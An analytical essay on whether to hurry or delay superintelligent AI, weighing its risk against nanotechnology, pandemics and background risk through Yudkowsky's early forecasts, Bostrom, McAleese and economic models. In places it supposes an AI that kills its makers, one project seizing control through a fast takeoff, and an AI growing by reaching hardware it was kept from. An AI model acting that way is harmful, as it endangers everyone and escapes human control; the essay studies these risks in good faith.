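Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, written around 2009, twenty years after Foresight's first conference, revisits the old question of whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. Its author's intuition was that "real" AI was about a decade away and "real" nanotechnology a decade after that, which would put nanotechnology around 2029. In 2000, Yudkowsky had estimated that nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI.

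The author thought that both fields had begun with a clear and powerful vision, and that funding had then attracted many people who cared more about the money. Most research turned to near-term uses and did little for the original goal. This may help explain Yudkowsky's error. He had moved his predicted date for nanotechnology earlier, partly because of announcements of large investments, but much of what researchers called nanotechnology had little to do with assemblers.

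Whether to hurry AI depends heavily on whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first. By Open Philanthropy's reasoning, hurrying helps only if nanotechnology would arrive after a hurried AI but before an unhurried one.

Suppose that a hurried AI arrives in 2010 and an unhurried one in 2020, and that the risks are the same as before, 20% from an unhurried AI and 30% from nanotechnology. On Yudkowsky's revised curve, the chance that nanotechnology would arrive between those years was roughly one half. By the earlier break-even condition, hurrying was then worthwhile if it added less than 12 percentage points to the risk from AI. If the chance was really 1%, the limit was about a quarter of a percentage point. The mistake about the date was therefore enough to turn a fairly strong case for hurrying into a very weak one, even with the same assumption about how deadly nanotechnology would be.

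Foresight still argues that AI should come first. It warns of "a world of nano-weapons but no nanofactories", and compares humanity to children lost in a forest full of wolves and bears. Giving them guns would be a difficult decision, but giving them a well-built AI could be like giving them an adult. This is Bostrom's ordering argument. It still holds even though the predicted dates were missed, but it gives much less reason to hurry when the preferred order is already the likely one.

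### What survival does and doesn't show

Humanity's survival so far is little evidence of how dangerous nanotechnology would be, because nobody has built an assembler. Even surviving its development would be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If the world develops nanotechnology and survives, they should lower the chance that 30% was right only from 50% to about 44%. Gubrud's arguments about first strikes and arms races are about as strong or as weak as they were in 1997.

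Survival is also problematic as evidence because, if a nanowar had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice that Yudkowsky had been right. Some people conclude that survivors can learn nothing from having survived. But the state of laboratory research is good evidence that nanotechnology was a long way off in 2015, whether or not survival counts as evidence. A world that had narrowly escaped a nanowar would probably contain working assemblers, or at least machines close to them. Instead, one of the leading groups is placing carbon atoms two at a time near absolute zero.

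The record doesn't show that nanotechnology will stay a long way off, either. Researchers have made the kind of demonstration the National Research Council asked for, and better tools might speed up the next stages.

### Other dangers in nanotechnology's place

Someone who wants to speed up AI development can reply that nanotechnology was only one example. Joy also feared engineered plagues, and a friendly superintelligence might prevent those too.

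This is a fair reply, but the risk estimates would have to be redone for pathogens. A pathogen doesn't require anyone to invent an assembler first, so the danger may be closer. But a disease would have to reach every isolated group to cause extinction, whereas Yudkowsky feared weapons that could destroy all life in the solar system. People can also work directly on vaccines and early detection. A donor worried about plagues should compare AI with those defences before concluding that she has to gamble on a hurried AI.

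The total risk from sources other than AI may be much smaller than Yudkowsky imagined. By Open Philanthropy's calculation, it came to about 0.16 percentage points a year, so getting a safe AI ten years earlier would avoid roughly 1.6 points. That reduction is worth having, but haste could easily add more than that to the risk from AI. Replacing each deadline as it passes is also suspicious, because if a missed date never weakens the case for haste, the dates probably gave it little support.

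### Very small chances and very large stakes

A defender of haste might still argue that even if nanotechnology is probably far away, there is a tiny chance it will arrive soon and kill everyone, and that the loss would be enormous because the future is so large.

The partly joking post that attributes a 70% extinction forecast to Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to an extreme case. It assumes that the future could contain 10^52 lives, so a one in 10^40 chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 a life, which the post gives as the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate, people should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build a friendly AI. The author then claims at least a one in 10^48 chance of building it himself, and asks for $1 million a year for ten or twenty years. By the same arithmetic, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million, which is more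 than the $10 million to $20 million he requests.

The joke works because nobody could know that his chance is one in 10^48 rather than one in 10^60, or zero. But the argument people made in 1999 did not depend on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky thought humanity would probably not survive, and a 70% risk would justify drastic action even for someone who cared only about people already alive. His mistake was being far too confident in that large probability. The joke is a better criticism of anyone who gives up that probability but keeps the conclusion.

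The same arithmetic also applies to the risk of hurrying. If rushing has a one in 10^40 chance of preventing extinction by nanotechnology, it may also have a one in 10^40 chance of causing extinction by AI. Let *V* be the value of the future, *b* the amount by which haste lowers the other risks, and *c* the amount by which it raises the risk from AI. Haste is then worth:

*V*(*b* − *c*)

This can't be positive if *c* is larger than *b*, however large *V* is. The size of the future makes the decision more important but doesn't determine which choice is better. Yudkowsky made a related point in his plan when he wrote that what matters is how far an action *shifts* the probabilities. A donor therefore needs some evidence about which shift is larger, and invented numbers don't provide any, however large they are.

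This reply solves only part of the problem. It removes vast stakes as a reason to prefer haste to caution, because both affect the same future, but vast stakes might still be a reason to put either one ahead of every ordinary good cause. The post also suggests that the number of future lives might be infinite, in which case people should spend an infinite amount on speed. But then any chance that caution saves the future also has infinite value, so the two can't be ranked by arithmetic.

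## Whether waiting makes the dangerous technology safer

Suppose nanotechnology really had been due in 2010. Waiting past that date for a safer AI would have been dangerous, but it could still have been the better choice if the extra years made the AI much safer. In his papers of 2002 and 2003, Bostrom treated superintelligence as equally risky whenever it arrived. He repeated his ordering argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but pointed out that it depends on that assumption. If the risk declines over time, he wrote, it might be better to delay superintelligence, even though that would leave more time for other catastrophes. He thought there were "quite strong reasons" to expect the risk to decline significantly over several decades.

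### State risks and step risks

In the book, Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, the longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, the more likely it is to suffer a strike. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it may depend very little on how long the transition takes. Running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, and it helps much more to learn where the mines are before setting out.

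Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if the AI improved very quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared. He also thought the current state risk was fairly low, with an existential catastrophe very unlikely within ten years if technology stayed as it was, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might leave people much better prepared.

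Nanotechnology poses both a one-time risk and a continuing one. Building the first assembler might cause an accident, but Gubrud and Yudkowsky were mostly afraid that rival governments would then have nanotechnological weapons and could go to war in any year. Waiting therefore adds little risk until somebody builds an assembler, but may add a great deal after that.

### A rule for when to wait

Let *h* now stand for the yearly background risk, the chance that something other than AI kills everyone in a given year. Let *a*(*T*) be the risk from an AI that arrives in year *T* and, if it is friendly, removes all other dangers. Humanity's chance of survival is:

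e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *a*(*T*))

Another year of waiting costs a fraction *h* of whatever chance of survival people would otherwise have had, which is 1 − *a*. So waiting another year is worthwhile as long as *a* falls during that year by more than:

*h*(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 20% and *h* is 0.2%, the AI's risk has to fall by only 0.16 percentage points a year to justify waiting. The more dangerous the AI is, the smaller the improvement needs to be, because a background catastrophe makes no difference if the AI would have killed everyone anyway. If *a* is 90%, a fall of 0.02 points a year is enough.

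Under Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates, waiting would have had to make AI safer much faster. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected nanowar before 2015. If the other 70% was all background risk, spread evenly over sixteen years, *h* was about 7.5% a year. To justify waiting, an AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone would have had to become safer by more than 6 percentage points a year. Hardly anyone could promise that pace, which would have eliminated the whole risk in about three years.

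This reading gives an upper bound on the background risk, since some of his 70% may have come from AI. If "making it" included surviving a superintelligence with even odds of being benevolent, he was giving humanity about a 60% chance of surviving the other risks. That makes *h* about 3.2%. With *a* at 50%, the AI had to become safer by 1.6 percentage points a year, which is still a lot but no longer absurd.

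The even spread is also unrealistic if nanotechnology arrives on a particular date. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% today and falls by one point a year, and nanotechnology will arrive in ten years with a 30% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. If people finish the AI just before nanotechnology arrives, they have a 60% chance of survival. If they finish it just after, they have only 42%. They would have to wait about another 26 years to get back to 60%, and waiting longer than that would give them a better chance than finishing before nanotechnology arrived. So it makes sense to finish just before such a deadline or long after it. If nanotechnology has a 70% chance of killing everyone, finishing the AI first is better however safe it would eventually become, because waiting can never give humanity more than a 30% chance.

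### An estimate from 2022

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Both guesses are very uncertain. The 50% is a compromise between 90% or more, which McAleese thought possible if nobody had done any safety work, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumed a lot of safety work.

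McAleese used Ord's figures for the background risk. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Natural pandemics have about a one in 10,000 chance, as do all other natural dangers together. Together, these risks add up to roughly 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from safety research. On these figures alone, people should clearly wait.

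McAleese's rule was to wait as long as a year's delay adds less than about one percentage point of other risk. This is stricter than necessary. If *a* is 50%, a one-point improvement justifies waiting even when the background risk is nearly 2% a year.

McAleese thought the best reason to speed up AI was the danger from other new technologies. Ord put the risk this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and one in 50 for other human-caused dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if these dangers were larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

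But when to build the AI depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk, not on the two totals. Spread over a century, the 8% risk from the other technologies is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so a year's delay is still well worth it if safety work in that year cuts the risk from AI by a full point. The other technologies would justify haste only if much of their danger came within a few years, or if safety research had almost stopped helping.

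McAleese's result depends mostly on the assumption that the risk from AI keeps falling by one percentage point every year. McAleese expected researchers to solve the easier problems first, but thought that a growing number of researchers and a better idea of what the final AI would look like would roughly make up for this. That is hard to believe when the risk is already low, because getting from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than getting from 50% to 49%.

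Suppose instead that the risk from AI halves every twenty years. Starting from 50%, it falls by about 1.7 points in the first year, but once it reaches 5% it falls by less than 0.2 points a year. There is then a level of AI risk below which further waiting does more harm than good:

*h* / (*h* + *k*)

The rate *k* is about 3.5% a year for a twenty-year halving time. The table shows how long people should wait.

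| Yearly background risk | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if AI risk starts at 50% | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.09% | 184 years | 157 years |
| 0.09% | 2.5% | 86 years | 60 years |
| 1% | 22% | 23 years | None |
| 7.5% | 68% | None | None |

The first row uses McAleese's background risk without new technologies, the second adds Ord's 8%, and the last uses the upper bound from Yudkowsky's estimate. Two people who agree about how quickly safety research helps could still disagree about *h*, and one would then wait for generations while the other would launch immediately. A donor who pays for defences against pandemics or nanoweapons lowers *h*, which can change which row applies and makes it safer to wait for a better AI.

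### Whether the background risk is really that low

Some people think the background risk is much higher than Ord's figures suggest. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that has spread across space. There must therefore be at least one step, often called the Great Filter, that almost nothing gets past between an ordinary star and such a civilisation. If that step is still ahead, humanity will probably fail at it too.

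A superintelligence that killed its makers and then remade the galaxy probably isn't the Great Filter, because astronomers should be able to see the result. So if the filter lies ahead of us, the worst dangers may well come before AI and may be ones nobody has thought of.

Readers of the post objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet, so the absence of aliens does not rule out AI as the filter. They also argued that the known dangers do not look deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the hard step is in the past, perhaps in the origin of cells.

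The argument is also a strange reason to hurry. If civilisations could usually save themselves by rushing to build a superintelligence, some of them would presumably have done so and spread across space. If the filter lies ahead, almost nobody builds one in time, or building one doesn't help. Amodei herself thought the argument suggested that AI was harder to build than people expect. That may be a reason to set *h* higher than McAleese did, but it doesn't show that racing is likely to work.

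### What might improve in the meantime

The simplest reason for *a* to fall is that people keep working on safety. In 2014, Bostrom thought most of the best ideas for controlling a superintelligence were no more than about ten years old, and some had appeared while he was writing *Superintelligence*. He expected a lot more progress over the next few decades, and thought it might continue for a century or more if the problem turned out to be very hard. This counts most against extremely early dates, such as 2005, which Yudkowsky had once preferred. By 2005 he had turned against his own earlier designs, which made him much less likely to run one, though the designs themselves were no safer.

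Society might also become better at handling a dangerous technology. Bostrom mentioned declining violence, closer international cooperation and a public more used to thinking about global risks, and said the strength of this argument depends on how optimistic one is about such trends. They can also reverse, and McAleese worried that a war between major powers, or conflict over climate change, would wreck cooperation and encourage countries to develop new technologies recklessly. People who expect relations between states to get worse may prefer to build AI sooner, or at least to agree on safety rules while they still can.

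Waiting might also let smarter people do the work. Genetic selection or engineering could produce researchers who speed up both AI and AI safety. McAleese thought safety would probably benefit more, because people may be able to build an AI by trial and error, whereas making it safe may require getting things right in advance. But the first such researchers would have to grow up before they could help, so a delay of five or ten years would be too short.

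Others, like den Otter, hoped to wait for uploading. Bostrom thought copies of human brains might be easier to understand than an AI and might keep human values, although he was unsure about both. But the uploaded people might later build an AI anyway, and humanity would then have to survive two transitions. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people build it directly, and the arrival of uploads has a 10% chance. Waiting for uploads is then worthwhile only if they can reduce the risk from the later AI to below about 11%. Before anyone manages an upload, research on copying brains might also teach people enough to build a brain-like AI that nobody understands.

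### Why more computing power could make a late AI worse

Computers keep improving while people wait, which can create a hardware overhang, where far more computing power is available than the first working AI needs. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, as Yudkowsky's early calculation assumed, hardware will be about a hundred times cheaper after a ten-year delay in the software. The first team to succeed could then run a hundred copies of its AI, or perhaps one copy a hundred times as fast, for what a single copy would have cost ten years earlier.

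According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress would probably make the AI's rise faster. A faster rise would make one project more likely to end up in control. He saw this as partly an advantage, because it could end dangerous competition. But people would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to keep the AI away from the hardware it needed to grow. On balance, he thought faster hardware progress was bad.

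How much the extra speed matters depends on how fast an early AI would improve. If it would go from human level to superintelligence in a few days, and nobody could do much in that time, it makes little difference that a later one would take a few hours. The overhang argument is much stronger for people who think an early AI would improve over years, giving everyone time to notice and correct mistakes.

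Cheap hardware also lets more people build an AI. A project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million after ten years of the same price decline. McAleese feared that small laboratories would have no money for safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to spot, and that more competitors would make the race worse. In the extreme case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer.

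Yudkowsky wanted to keep a seed AI ready in case nanotechnology came first, and that AI relied on this kind of overhang. This "brute-force" AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching many more possibilities. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his figures, Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov two, which made the machine about a billionth as smart.

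He thought the computers it needed would probably be among the first products of nanotechnology, so the Singularity could follow almost as soon as they were available. He expected to buy them on the open market, or to get them from Zyvex if it made the breakthrough.

Yudkowsky didn't know whether brute force could produce human intelligence, but he thought evolution's success made it worth a try. Chess is of limited use as a comparison because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, so a machine that examines more positions will usually play better. Nobody had defined a good outcome for humanity that precisely, and a machine with the wrong goal would use a wider search to find better ways of achieving it.

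By 2008 Yudkowsky regarded these computers as a danger, because if he could buy them, so could everyone else. The risk from AI might therefore fall for many years as safety research advances, then jump when very cheap computers let careless people build an AI without understanding it. If so, someone who otherwise favours waiting would also have a deadline.

McAleese suggested delaying that deadline by slowing hardware as well as AI software, so that the first organisations able to build a superintelligence would be few, large and easy to watch. This would be difficult because chip manufacturers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. A more modest proposal was for companies that rent out computing power to refuse large amounts of it to organisations they can't trust. The alternative is for well-funded laboratories to buy enough hardware to build a superintelligence before anyone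 else can afford to. But this brings AI forward, and McAleese thought it could easily increase the total risk.

### Whether people can learn safety in advance

Another objection to waiting is that people may not use the time. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's main arguments, includes one against slowing AI down. It goes roughly like this:

1. Making superintelligence safe will take a long period of serious preparation.
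2. Society will start to prepare only when it takes the prospect seriously, and it will do that only once a large research effort is under way.
3. The earlier this effort starts, the longer it will take, because researchers begin with worse tools.
4. **So:** an early start gives society more time to prepare.

Suppose researchers who start in 2000 need forty years to build a superintelligence, and researchers who start in 2020 need twenty-five. The early start produces it five years sooner, in 2040 instead of 2045, but gives society forty years to prepare instead of twenty-five.

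This is a decent argument for starting early, but not for finishing early. Yudkowsky wanted to start in 2000 and finish within ten years, which would have left society with less time to prepare than either group in the example had. The argument also assumes that a large AI project mostly alarms people into working on safety, when it might instead persuade them to start rival projects.

There is a related worry that early safety research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this by letting safety knowledge lose value as AI becomes more capable. After a gain in capability of Δ*F*, the fraction of the old knowledge that is still useful is:

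e^(−*d*Δ*F*)

The paper compares plans that differ only in when developers insert one extra pause for safety research. If *d* is about 0.69, half the value of earlier safety research survives each unit of progress. Stronger AI may also make safety research more productive, so a month of work can yield more later than now.

Suppose a pause produces one unit of safety knowledge whenever it happens, and each unit of AI progress halves what remains of that knowledge. If developers pause now, only a quarter of a unit is left after AI has advanced by two units. If they wait until then to pause, they have the whole unit when they need it, but they go through the earlier stages without it. So a late pause makes sense if the early stages are fairly harmless and knowledge goes out of date quickly. An early pause is better if knowledge keeps its value and research never gets more productive, because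 the knowledge then protects people for longer.

In 2000, nobody had an AI that was close to dangerous or knew what a dangerous one would look like. Work on making a program like Eurisko friendly might have been almost useless for a neural network. A year's delay then may therefore have improved safety much less than a year's delay shortly before the first superintelligence would. But several developers could be close to finishing by that later point, which is when stopping is hardest.

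### Faster technology in general

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask what happens if technology as a whole advances faster. They add up the yearly risk over all future time. If the total is *X*, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*), so a total of 0.5 means about a 61% chance.

They begin with the case in which the yearly risk depends only on what technology exists. Suppose humanity would spend ten years at a stage with a 1% yearly risk. If progress is twice as fast, it spends five years there, and the risk from that stage drops from about 10% to about 5%. Faster progress therefore lowers the sum of the yearly risks, unless that sum is infinite and humanity is doomed anyway. If humanity stopped forever at a stage with a constant yearly risk, however small, it would eventually go extinct. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he called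 life as we know it "meta-unstable".

The result can reverse if safety measures improve with the calendar, whatever technology does. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks over time:

(1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^(−2)

The exponent *k* sets how fast technology grows. If *k* is 0.5, the total risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If *k* is 1.5, technology grows faster than the safety measures, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. Something like this case applies if governments and safety researchers need a certain number of years, whatever else happens.

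The two authors are more optimistic about speed because they expect good policy to respond to it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so spending more on safety makes sense. Expecting faster future growth also makes survival more valuable now. They conclude that faster progress would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged if regulation is optimal, even if the regulator cares little about the distant future.

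That is a large "if", because nobody chooses the best policy for everyone in a race between rival developers.

They then consider risk that comes from developing a technology, such as building an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Here the yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for a given amount of progress but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel and speed makes no direct difference to the total risk. If ζ is 2, the total risk doubles. This could happen if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, perhaps because a sequence lets people learn from each one before starting the next. Better policy might still offset the added risk, so they call the overall effect ambiguous.

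The model's main limitation for the donor is that it has only one number for all technology. She wants to move AI ahead of nanotechnology, and speeding up both equally would leave them in the same order. The case for getting through a dangerous period quickly also applies better to a world that already has nanoweapons than to the creation of the first superintelligence, where the main danger is in creating it at all.

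*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a different reason to accept the risk, that AI could make people much richer. In one version, the risk of extinction grows as AI raises consumption. Whether a social planner should accept that risk depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering, which economists measure by relative risk aversion, θ. The planner tolerates very little extinction risk if θ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but tolerates much more if θ is 1 or less, in which case the amount depends substantially on how fast growth is.

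To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose life at today's level of consumption is worth 4 units. If θ is 2, even infinite wealth might raise its value to only 5, so nobody should accept more than a 20% risk of extinction for it. If θ is 1, a thousandfold increase in consumption would raise that value to about 10.9, which could justify a risk of up to 63%.

This doesn't help much with Yudkowsky's original choice, since he wanted AI early to keep people alive rather than to make them rich. The planner in the model can also avoid the danger by never building the AI, an option that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom thought humanity really had.
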